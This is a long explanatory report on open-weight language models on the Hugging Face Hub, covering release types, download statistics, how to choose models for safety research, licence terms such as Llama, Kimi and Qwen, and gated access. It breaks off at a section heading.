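# Open-weight models as a research resource: obtaining, running and independently evaluating models from the Hugging Face Hub

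## What an open-weight release is and what the Hugging Face Hub does

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, as are Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Developers usually release them on the Hugging Face Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosts models, datasets and demonstrations. At the latest editions of three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered papers that used only closed ones by three to one. This figure comes from a Hugging Face report, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

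### Weights, checkpoints and two kinds of language model

A language model processes text as a sequence of short pieces, called tokens, and computes how likely each possible token is to come next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The model's code defines the form of that computation, and the weights are the numbers it uses. The weights start random, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. A model's knowledge and behavior depend mostly on its weights, so a developer who published only the code would share little of the model.

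The weights come as large but ordinary files. The Hub's public listing, Hugging Face's *Models*, shows 28 billion weights for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up about 56 gigabytes. A model the size of Llama 4 has hundreds of billions of weights and can take up several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Most releases contain only the final one. A few developers also publish earlier checkpoints, which researchers can use to look for when an ability or unwanted behavior first appeared.

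Training a language model usually has two stages, and developers often publish the result of each. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the question "How do I descale a kettle?", a base model may answer it or may continue with more household questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In the second stage, the developer trains the base model further on requests paired with good responses, and often on ratings of its own answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which treats the question as a request and usually refuses some kinds of request. Names often include a suffix such as "Base" or "Instruct", but developers do not have to use one. Anyone testing safety needs to know which kind they have. A base model has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, so its compliance shows little about how well the developer's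 refusal training works.

### Downloading a model and prompting it through an API

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers. A user sends a prompt through an API (application programming interface), and the company runs the model and returns a response. That response also depends on what the company has added around the model, which can include hidden instructions and filters on inputs and outputs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, notes in its comparison of test scores that the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is for a deployed system with fallbacks, not a single model on its own.

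Someone who downloads a model's weights can inspect and change any of them, record the intermediate values the model computes, train it further, and run exactly the same files a year later. The developer cannot take back or repair the downloaded copy. The user also has to do the work that a company would otherwise do, such as finding the hardware, choosing the settings and adding any filters.

A test of downloaded weights covers the refusals that the developer trained into the model, without the filters a host might add, while a test through an API covers the whole product, and the tester often cannot tell which part of it blocked a request. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* describes a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than forty researchers, builders and policy experts. It argues that nobody can judge safety from the weights alone, because moderation, safeguards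 and the place of deployment all affect the risk. This is a fair warning against reading too much into tests of bare weights, but it is less reassuring about models that anyone can download, since each user decides which of those protections to keep.

Researchers can also use an open-weight model through an API. Companies called inference providers run these models on their own machines and sell access to them, and the Hub offers a common way to reach these providers. Researchers then don't need to rent hardware, but they give up most of the control they would have over a downloaded model.

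### Why open-weight is not the same as open-source

In software, "open source" means that anyone may use, study, change and share a program, and has the source code needed to do so. Hugging Face and many others also call open-weight models "open source". The essay *open weights open source* objects that this usage distorts the older term and could make publishing weights "seem more virtuous than it is".

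The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the software definition, has written a separate one for AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition keeps the same four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. It adds that people can exercise those freedoms only if they have the form of the system that one would want for modifying it. For a machine-learning system, that form has three parts:

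- **Data information.** The developer must describe all the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description covers where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It extends to data that the developer cannot share, and it must list where to obtain whatever is public or for sale.
- **Code.** The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data.
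- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights themselves, on terms that OSI approves.

OSI's definition also applies when a developer releases only the weights and calls them open source. To qualify as "Open Source weights", they must come with the data information and code that produced them.

Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) AI definition. (Mozilla's chart prints the ten criteria of OSI's older software definition beside this finding, but the data requirement comes from the AI definition.) OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence OSI has approved for software, but OSI cautions that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. Full releases exist outside Mozilla's sixteen.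 The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models with the training data, training code and evaluation methods, and Mozilla's introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code for a national model.

Some critics think OSI's definition is too lenient. The security researcher Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, calls it "terrible" because it lets a developer keep training data secret. Schneier argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, since the data programs the model. The Open Source Initiative, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, replies that data and source code are not equivalent. Practitioners who want to change a trained model mostly start from the weights and do not necessarily go back to the original data.

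OSI has the better case if the aim is to modify a model, because fine-tuning works well without the original data. Schneier's objection is stronger if the aim is to study a model, and OSI itself grants that training data matters for that purpose. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether a model scored well on a test because the questions were in its training data. A thorough description of the data would help, but the evaluator would need the data itself to search for the questions.

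Other schemes replace the yes-or-no label with degrees. Mozilla's framework treats openness as a gradient across data, code, weights and documentation. The analyst firm RedMonk describes a G7 scheme whose top tier, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires every asset to be open. The lower tiers are "Open Source AI", which requires the full training code but not necessarily the data, and "Open Weights AI", which requires an OSI-approved licence. From here on, this report uses "open-weight" in its looser, common sense of any model with downloadable weights, whatever the licence.

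| Kind of release | Weights | Training code | Full description of data | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, API only | No | No | No | No |
| Open-weight | Yes | Usually not | Usually not | Usually not |
| Open-source under the OSI definition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Open-source with open data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What the Hub holds

The basic unit of the Hub is the repository, a folder whose history is tracked with Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. Every change creates a commit with its own identifying code, or hash, so a researcher can name the exact revision they tested and other people can fetch the same files. Each repository's address combines an owner and a name, such as Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B. The owner is the first thing to check, because anyone can upload a copy of someone else's model under a similar name.

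The Hub has three kinds of repository. Model repositories contain weights, configuration files and documentation. Dataset repositories contain data such as training sets and benchmark questions, and users can stream the larger ones without downloading them whole. Spaces contain small web applications, usually demonstrations that let a visitor try a model in the browser. Hugging Face also offers storage "buckets" for files that change often, such as checkpoints during a training run. Buckets keep no version history, so they are a poor place for files that a published study will cite.

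Each model repository should have a model card, a text file named README.md that the Hub displays as the model's front page. In *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks the uploader to describe the model, its intended uses and limitations, how they trained it, which datasets they used and how it scored on tests. The file begins with a block of structured fields, which the Hub uses to display the licence, link the datasets and let visitors filter searches. The uploader writes the whole card, so it is best read as the developer's own account.

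One of those fields, base_model, records where a model came from. People constantly make new models out of existing ones, and the Hub recognises four relations between such a derivative and its parent:

- a *finetune*, which someone has trained further on new data;
- an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that works only together with the parent;
- a *quantized* copy, which stores the same weights with fewer bits each to save memory;
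- a *merge*, which combines the weights of two or more parents.

A compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, would carry these two lines in its card:

```
base_model: Qwen/Qwen3.8-27B
base_model_relation: quantized
```

The Hub uses these entries to draw a "model tree" on each page, and visitors can list the recorded derivatives of a given parent. If the uploader leaves out the second line, the Hub infers the relation.

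The "base model" field names a model's parent, which may itself be instruction-tuned. The example in Hugging Face's documentation is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model. The model tree depends on people filling in this field. In *add base model metadata*, davanstrien, a member of Hugging Face's staff, proposed adding the missing link to an IBM instruction-tuned model, and a maintainer accepted the change. Without such corrections, a derivative can be missing from searches that start at the parent's page. For similar reasons, counts of derivatives vary with the method. In its spring report on the state of open source, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives of the Qwen family, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen".

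### From BERT to the present

Developers were publishing model weights before today's chatbots existed. Google released the weights of BERT, a model for analysing text, in late 2018. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version until November, citing the risk of misuse, which started an argument over whether some weights are too dangerous to publish. In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama models to approved researchers. Someone leaked the weights within days, and that July Meta released Llama 2 for general download under its own licence. Llama models then dominated the Hub's list of most-liked models until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. R1 went to the top of the list, and other Chinese companies followed DeepSeek's example. According to Hugging Face, Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024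 to more than a hundred in 2025. The financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), reported from Hugging Face's summer survey that most American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

The Hub has grown quickly over the same period, from 2.43 million public models at the start of 2026 to 2.96 million by the end of July and 3,192,960 on 28 October. It also has more than a million datasets and about 1.5 million Spaces. These totals are a poor measure of how many distinct models exist, since a large share of uploads are copies and variants, and most attract hardly any downloads. On the October listing, the first page of thirty trending models included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash four times: DeepSeek's own release, a compressed copy from another group, and two versions whose names indicate that someone has removed the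 model's refusals. In September 2026, about one in seven new repositories came from a program that identified itself as an AI agent. For comparison, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a hand-picked index of the open-weight models its editors consider important, lists 817.

The strongest open-weight families in late 2026 are mostly Chinese: Kimi from Moonshot AI, GLM from Z.ai, DeepSeek, and Alibaba's Qwen. American companies have returned to the field with Nvidia's Nemotron, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling and a new open model from Meta. The best open models trail the best closed ones by two to five months according to Hugging Face's autumn report, as 凤凰网 summarises it, and by about four months according to Mozilla. The gap depends heavily on the task. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, against 70% for Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader.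 On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 13% and most of the other open models scored under 10%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 63%.

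## Choosing which model to study

The right model to study depends on the research question. The most capable model makes sense for testing whether open models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because a weaker model's failures show little about what an attacker could do with a stronger one. A widely used model is better for learning what risks people face today. Someone checking or extending an earlier result needs the model used in the earlier paper. Studying how training produced a behavior may require a model whose developer also released the training data and intermediate checkpoints.

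Hardware narrows the choice further. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, so even a copy compressed to half a byte per weight would take up 1.4 terabytes. Moonshot concentrates on very large models, while Alibaba releases Qwen in many sizes, according to 华尔街见闻's report on Hugging Face's summer survey. A group with one or two graphics cards can therefore run some version of Qwen but not Kimi K3. The most capable model also changes quickly. According to Hugging Face's spring report, active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average, which is less time than most studies take.

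### How the Hub counts a download

Each model's page on the Hub shows a download count, which is an imperfect measure of use because it counts requests to the Hub's servers. A large model can consist of dozens of files, so the Hub counts requests only for certain "query files", according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. The default is config.json, a small text file that holds the model's settings. A GET request, which fetches the file, counts as a download, and so does a HEAD request, which fetches only information about the file. A program that reads config.json therefore adds one to the count even if it never downloads the weights.

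The Hub counts downloads differently for GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. It counts every GGUF file, so copying a repository with eight compressed versions of a model adds eight downloads. For datasets, the Hub counts all requests from one internet address within five minutes as a single download, according to Hugging Face's *Datasets Download Stats*. The published rule for models has no such window, and Hugging Face tells publishers that their daily figures include repeat downloads by the same user.

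Automated systems can account for most of an old model's download count. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. The most extreme count is for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which turns sentences into lists of numbers for use in search. 华尔街见闻 reported that it had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026 and only 5,156 likes. Some of those downloads surely come from real use in working software, but the count doesn't distinguish them from automatic fetching.

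When other accounts re-upload a model, its downloads are split among several owners. In Longpre and colleagues' data, lmstudio-community, which mostly repackages other developers' models, had the most downloads among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, with 16.4% of the total. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% and Qwen's had 4.6%, so both developers' models probably reached more people than these shares suggest.

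The download count also misses a lot of use. A company can download a model once and serve it to millions of customers, and people can get the same weights from other sites, such as ModelScope. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes one example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which came out in December 2025. By January it accounted for 27% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' prompts to many models, but its Hub downloads had not risen to match.

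Even all-time totals can go down. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user posted daily readings from June 2026. The total for Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million in five days, and the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell by 10%. Hugging Face staff replied that this was a known issue. A study that cites a download count should therefore give the date and say whether the figure covers 30 days or all time. Hugging Face also warns researchers that the counts are less reliable for fine-grained rankings.

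### What the large surveys found

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Their main analysis also counted a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time, to exclude old models that software keeps fetching automatically.

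The revised version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* repeats the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. Both times, downloads became less concentrated and then more concentrated again in 2025, but without a limit, BERT and other old models accounted for a much larger share of them. The one-year limit is sensible for tracking trends but less suited to choosing a research model, because it also excludes real use of older models. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, drops out after a year, although 11% of new derivatives in February 2026 were still based on Llama models.

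Lambert and Brand covered a much narrower group, about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. They combined historical data from Hugging Face with their own daily readings of the Hub's public totals, and removed suspicious spikes from the older data. By their count, Chinese models overtook American ones in late July 2025. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, against 723 million for the American models.

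Longpre and colleagues also put China ahead, but with only 17.1% of recent downloads against 15.8% for the US. Hugging Face's spring report gives China 41% over the past year. Much of the gap between the two academic counts comes from what they include. More than half of the recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data went to individual users and international online groups, many of whom adapt or repackage other developers' models. Lambert and Brand list models from established developers and assign each to a region. In all of the surveys, China passed the US in 2025, but the reported size of its share differs.

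Downloads are heavily concentrated. Hugging Face's summer survey, as reported by 华尔街见闻, found that 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and that 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. The second figure would mean that about 426,000 models had 200 or more, half as many as Longpre and colleagues found a year earlier, so the two surveys must have used different counting methods. The spring report's claim that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads is more misleading, because in Longpre and colleagues' paper that percentage is the combined share of the 2,875 models that made the weekly top 200 at least once in five years.

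Small models dominate downloads too, although what counts as "small" depends on the group. Across the whole Hub, models with under 1 billion parameters (weights) account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion for 1%. Many of the smallest are tools like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which don't generate text. Among Lambert and Brand's language models, the most popular class was 7 to 9 billion, with a third of downloads. Small models lead partly because developers release so many of them. In Hugging Face's spring report, which compared only the ten leading models in each size class, the median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had about four times the downloads of the median model above 100 billion.

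To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand propose a Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads that model m has collected t days after its release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count at the same age among leading models in the same size class, b. Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, when the tenth-place figure for its class was about 500,000, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days. An early score, whether high or low, is not a forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, stayed below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand monitored, yet by May 2026 it had the fourth-highest total among models above 250 billion parameters. Interconnects shows the score for individual models in its Artifacts Hub, next to their licences and download counts.

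### Four rankings, four answers

In spring 2026, a group that wanted to test the safety of "the most popular open-weight language model" would have found a different model at the top of each of the obvious rankings.

| Ranking | First place | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, with 206.8 million | Which models does software fetch most often? |
| Likes | DeepSeek-R1 | Which releases have caught developers' attention? |
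| Derivatives | The Qwen family, with 69% of new ones in February | Whose flaws could many other models inherit? |
| Mentions in papers from 2025 | The Llama family, with 33% in a small sample | Which model makes results comparable with earlier work? |

Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct accepts images as well as text and has about 2 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-R1. It takes little compute to run, and testing it would be relevant to people who build small models into their software. New and exciting releases tend to attract more likes. For example, 凤凰网 reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, published in August 2026, collected nearly 19,000 likes in under three months. In the summer survey, only one model was in both the top 25 by downloads and the top 25 by likes.

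Derivatives are better evidence that people build on a model, since each takes some effort to make and upload. The summer survey counted more than 150,000 derivatives of Qwen, with about 200 new ones a day, and the fall survey counted more than 170,000. But some uploads are automated or spam, which Lambert and Brand blame for an odd peak in June 2024. Their count leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only convert a model for local use. It also groups derivatives by model family, so the group would still have to choose a model within the family, for instance by comparing the model trees on the Hub.

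The figures for papers come from Keenable's *Qwen overtook Llama in the 2026 research sample*, an automated search of preprints. Up to late August 2026, Qwen had 20 of 67 mentions, Llama had 12, and DeepSeek, despite its many likes, had 2. With numbers this small, the order could easily change in another sample. *Who Powers Open-Source AI Research?* (Wolf and Ríos, 2026) used a larger set, the 6,524 papers that Hugging Face featured in its Daily Papers during 2025. Those papers are not a random sample either, since one curator and the site's users chose most of them. Researchers planning a replication would learn more from reading the five or ten papers closest to their study and noting the exact models used than from these counts.

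None of the four rankings measures how many people talk to a model. OpenRouter's figures come closer. In January 2026, DeepSeek led them with 31% of open-model tokens. Longpre and colleagues rejected this source because OpenRouter has a limited selection and user base, and because its figures favor models that have no API elsewhere. Lambert and Brand use it alongside downloads. That seems reasonable for very large models, which most people can only use through a host, but OpenRouter's figures would miss most use of a model that runs on a laptop.

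### Models with open data and checkpoints

Popularity is little help in choosing a model for research on training. According to Longpre and colleagues, models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022, but only about 39% in 2025. The OLMo models are among the few recent ones with available training data, and they also come with intermediate checkpoints.

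Besides searching the training data for benchmark questions, a researcher can run the same test on successive checkpoints to find when an unwanted behavior appears. If the developer has also published the order of the training data, the researcher can then examine what the model was trained on just before the change. With only the final weights of Qwen or Llama, the researcher would have to guess at much of this.

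The drawback is that few people use these models. OLMo had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, while Qwen gained more than 600 million between September and March. A result about OLMo might therefore not hold for widely deployed models. To address this, researchers can look for the cause of a behavior in OLMo, where the data is available, and then check whether the same behavior occurs in a popular model.

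Nvidia's Nemotron family is a compromise, with stronger models and some open datasets. Nvidia's *How Open Models Are Driving AI Research* counts 145 papers at ICML 2026 that cite Nemotron. This is the company's own count, and a paper can cite a model or dataset without studying it. Before choosing such a model, a researcher should check whether the released data covers the stage of training they want to study.

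### What research loses by relying on Qwen and Llama

Using the same models as everyone else makes results easier to compare and easier for other groups to check, and most tools already work with those models. But researchers can mistake a peculiarity of one model family for a fact about language models in general. If ten groups find that a certain kind of prompt gets past a model's refusals, and all ten used Qwen, they have strong evidence about Qwen and much weaker evidence about other models. It is unclear how often researchers make this mistake.

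Testing several models does not always help, because models with different names can share most of their training. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the most downloaded models of its size, by training Qwen2.5-32B on text that R1 had written. A study that compares these two models therefore covers only one pretraining run. Picking models from different countries does not guarantee separate pretraining either, since many large American models are adaptations of Chinese ones.

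Familiar models can also fall out of use while researchers go on studying them. In January 2025 Llama accounted for 37% of the tokens that OpenRouter's ten leading open models processed. By August it had dropped out of the top ten, yet it was still the most mentioned family in Keenable's sample of that year's papers. This matters little for a study of how neural networks work in general, but a good deal for one that is meant to describe current risks. (Whether results carry over to closed models is a separate problem.)

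A fairly easy precaution is to repeat the main experiment on a model that another developer trained from scratch, and if possible on OLMo as well. An effect that appears in Qwen, Llama and OLMo is less likely to come from one company's data or methods. If the effect appears only in Qwen, the paper should present it as a finding about Qwen.

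## Reading the licence and getting access

After choosing a model, a researcher needs to know what its licence permits and, separately, whether its developer controls who can download it. Anyone can download GLM-5.3 without asking, but Z.ai wrote its own licence for it. Other developers use a standard, permissive licence but require users to complete an access form, known as a gate, before downloading the files.

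### Finding the terms that apply

Models in the same family can have different licences. The Qwen3.8 models have at least three. Qwen3.8-27B has Apache 2.0 (eWeek, *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*). The largest model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has a custom Qwen3.8-Max License, which sets a $50 million revenue threshold for businesses that host models or sell coding assistants, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has the Qwen Community License 1.0. Small models can have restrictive terms too. Qwen (2024) published Qwen2.5-3B under a research licence, but the larger Qwen2.5-7B under Apache 2.0.

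The licence label on a model's page may give little information about the terms. In the Hub's machine-readable record for Z.ai's *GLM-5.3*, the label is "other". Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* is labelled "kimi-k3.1-pro", so its terms may differ from those for Kimi K3. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public catalogue of licence texts, classifies an earlier Kimi licence as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. That is a fair summary, but it leaves out the condition Moonshot added.

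The full text of the licence is usually in a file called LICENSE in the model's repository. Developers can edit this file like any other, and Qwen updated the one for Qwen2.5-3B on the day it was created. A research team should save the licence with the commit hash of the revision it downloaded, so that it can later show which terms came with its copy.

### MIT and Apache 2.0

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish and sell the material for any purpose, as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 gives similar freedoms, but anyone who passes on a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. It also gives users permission to use the contributors' patents that cover the material, though a user who sues claiming that the material infringes a patent loses that permission. It gives no general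 right to use the developer's trademarks.

Under either licence, an evaluator may red-team the model (attack it on purpose to find its weaknesses) and publish its scores, however bad, without the developer's permission. They may also fine-tune the model, publish the altered weights and train another model on its outputs without asking.

*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes how these two licences spread. DeepSeek used a custom licence for V3 but switched to MIT with R1, and in 2025 many other Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0. In 2026 Google and Meta also moved to Apache 2.0, but several leading Chinese developers began adding restrictions. DeepSeek was not among them, at least up to early September; Interconnects lists MIT for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, released on 31 August.

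### Conditions for companies that host models

Moonshot's licence restrictions began with Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025 under the MIT licence with only one extra paragraph. Willison (2026) quotes that paragraph in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It requires a commercial product built on K2 to prominently display the model's name if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

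The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository keeps that rule, with the name changed to "Kimi K3", and adds a condition for companies that offer "Model as a Service". The licence defines this as giving outsiders access to the model, or to fine-tuning, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company that runs such a business must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over any twelve months. Products that use the model only within particular features are exempt, as are services that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else.

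The Qwen Community License 1.0, as copied by a user into a discussion on Qwen's page, is similar but stricter. It has no revenue threshold for hosting companies, so even small ones need a separate licence for commercial use. It also applies this rule to makers of "AI Work Assistants", meaning products mainly for coding or office work.

Z.ai's restriction affects far fewer companies. According to *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology firm noze, the GLM-5.3 License is almost word for word the MIT text, plus a condition for hosting companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue. They must pass a security review, whose scope and method Z.ai decides, before using the model commercially. Brand and Lambert note that the revenue of "affiliates" also counts, but the licence does not define the word. The Chinese version uses a term defined in Chinese law. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash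 has a plain MIT licence.

All three custom licences allow red-teaming, fine-tuning and publishing altered weights, and none restricts training on outputs or publishing scores. Most academic evaluators can therefore treat them much like the MIT licence, but two situations call for more care.

A university that opened an API so that outsiders could probe its fine-tuned Kimi K3 could arguably be running a Model as a Service business under the Kimi K3 License. The licence's revenue test counts all of an organisation's revenue, including income unrelated to AI, and most research universities take in more than $20 million a year. Free access for research probably would not count as a commercial purpose, but a paid testing service might.

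The other case involves safety researchers at companies that host models. The Kimi and Qwen licences exempt internal use, but only if the company does not make the model's outputs available to third parties. A paper with sample responses would make some outputs public, so the company would have to decide whether its study had a "commercial purpose", a term neither licence defines.

### Meta's Llama licence

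In August 2026 Meta released its newest open model, the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0 instead of the Llama licence (Hugging Face, 2026). Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, calls this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Saini (2026), in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*, quotes Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry group OpenUK, calling the new terms "markedly different from Llama". Meta also plans to publish the weights of the more capable Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

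The change does not affect the Llama models Meta has already published. Their licences still apply to them and to anything made from them, which matters because many researchers still study Llama.

Meta wrote a separate Community License for each Llama generation. The licences from Llama 3.1 onwards all let users run, modify and redistribute the model for free. But if a company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the model's release, the company gets no rights unless Meta chooses to grant them. Unlike the hosting clauses for Kimi and Qwen, this restriction has no exemption for internal use, so a safety team at Google would need Meta's permission even to test a Llama model privately.

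The licence also requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama to begin its name with "Llama", display "Built with Llama" prominently, and include a copy of the licence. The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, even if they contain none of Llama's weights. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences were stricter and prohibited using outputs to improve any other large language model.

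Every Llama licence incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans generating malware, helping to develop weapons and many other harmful activities, with no general exception for research. Since Llama 3.2, the policy has also banned intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures. Read literally, this could cover a study that trains away a model's refusals to see how easily an attacker could do the same. Meta is not publicly known to have sued a researcher over such work, and copies of Llama without refusals are easy to find on the Hub. Still, a university lawyer may not be comfortable relying on Meta not to enforce the ban.

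The policies for Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 also withhold the rights to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from people domiciled in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Users of a finished product that contains such a model are exempt. Llama 3.2 includes text-only models that people and companies in the EU may use, but all the Llama 4 models are multimodal. A research group based in the EU can therefore use Llama 4 in someone else's product, but it has no licence to download and study the weights.

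| Licence | Example | Who needs the developer's approval | Rules on names | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody | No general right to trademarks | None |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Hosting companies above $20 million a year, for commercial use | Very large products display "Kimi K3" | Unlawful use |
| Qwen Community License 1.0 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All hosting companies and makers of AI work assistants, for commercial use | Very large products display the model's name | Unlawful use |
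| GLM-5.3 License | GLM-5.3 | Hosting companies above $10 billion a year, for commercial use | None | None |
| Llama 4 Community License | Llama 4 | Companies above 700 million monthly users, for any use | "Built with Llama"; derivatives' names begin with "Llama" | A long list |

A researcher who uses one of these models through an API must also follow the host's terms. Databricks, which hosts models for business customers, forbids users from using Kimi's outputs to train any product or model that competes with Kimi. The Kimi K3 License has no such rule. Someone who wants to train a safety classifier on K3's answers would have clearer rights with a downloaded copy, or with a host whose terms don't cover outputs.

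### Getting through a gate

A developer can require people to request access before they download a model's files. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes the process, which from the user's side goes as follows:

1. Create a Hugging Face account and log in. Requests work only through a web browser, so a script cannot make them.
2. Open the model's page and read the conditions. The developer always receives the user's username and email address and can add other questions, such as the user's country, employer or intended use. Meta's forms for Llama ask for a full name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title.
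3. Agree to the conditions and send the request. By default, the Hub approves it automatically and the user can download the files at once. If the developer has chosen manual approval, the user has to wait for a decision.
4. Create an access token, which is a secret string that identifies the account to other software. To download files with a script, log in on that computer with the command `hf auth login` and enter the token. (Older guides use `huggingface-cli login`.)

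Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same steps for datasets. Evaluators need to know these steps too, because some benchmark publishers gate their questions.

The Hub grants access to gated models to individuals, not to organisations, so each member of a laboratory who wants to download one must apply. On a shared computer, the group should decide whose token to use, because the developer will see only that person's name. The licence determines whether one member may pass the files to the others.

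The developer can download a list of everyone who has requested access, with their names, email addresses, request dates and the decisions. This is awkward for independent evaluation, because a company can learn that a well-known critic has requested its model months before the critic publishes anything. It can also refuse the request, even if the model is under MIT or Apache 2.0, because neither licence requires developers to give everyone a copy. An ungated model is a better choice for evaluators who do not want the developer to know about a study in advance.

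A user whose access request is rejected can't submit another. The developer may give a reason of up to 200 characters but doesn't have to. Hugging Face leaves these decisions to the developer, so the only remedy is to contact the developer, who can accept the request or reset it so that the user can apply again. It therefore helps to fill in the form completely the first time and to give an institutional email address. Subscribers to Hugging Face's business plans can group several models and datasets behind one gate, and a single refusal then covers all of them.

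Developers can also withdraw access at any time without notice, even if the Hub approved the request automatically. A script that downloads the model again will then fail, so a team should keep its own copy from the first day, especially if the study will take months.

Some gates also exclude people in the European Union, because the Hub lets developers block visitors whose IP address appears to be in an EU country. Meta's rule for Llama 4 depends instead on where a person is domiciled. A researcher who lives in Berlin might get past the block while visiting Boston and still have no licence, while an American at a conference in Paris might be unable to download a model they are licensed to use.

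A gate controls access only to the official copy. In Hugging Face's example of an EU block, the model has an MIT licence, so anyone who gets through the gate could lawfully upload the files elsewhere. Gates can still be useful for checking applicants' identities. *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, a demonstration on the Hub, reproduces Z.ai's application form for cybersecurity partners as a gate with manual review. A developer could use this kind of gate to share a riskier model with established security researchers before, or instead of, releasing it publicly.

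### How licence terms get lost

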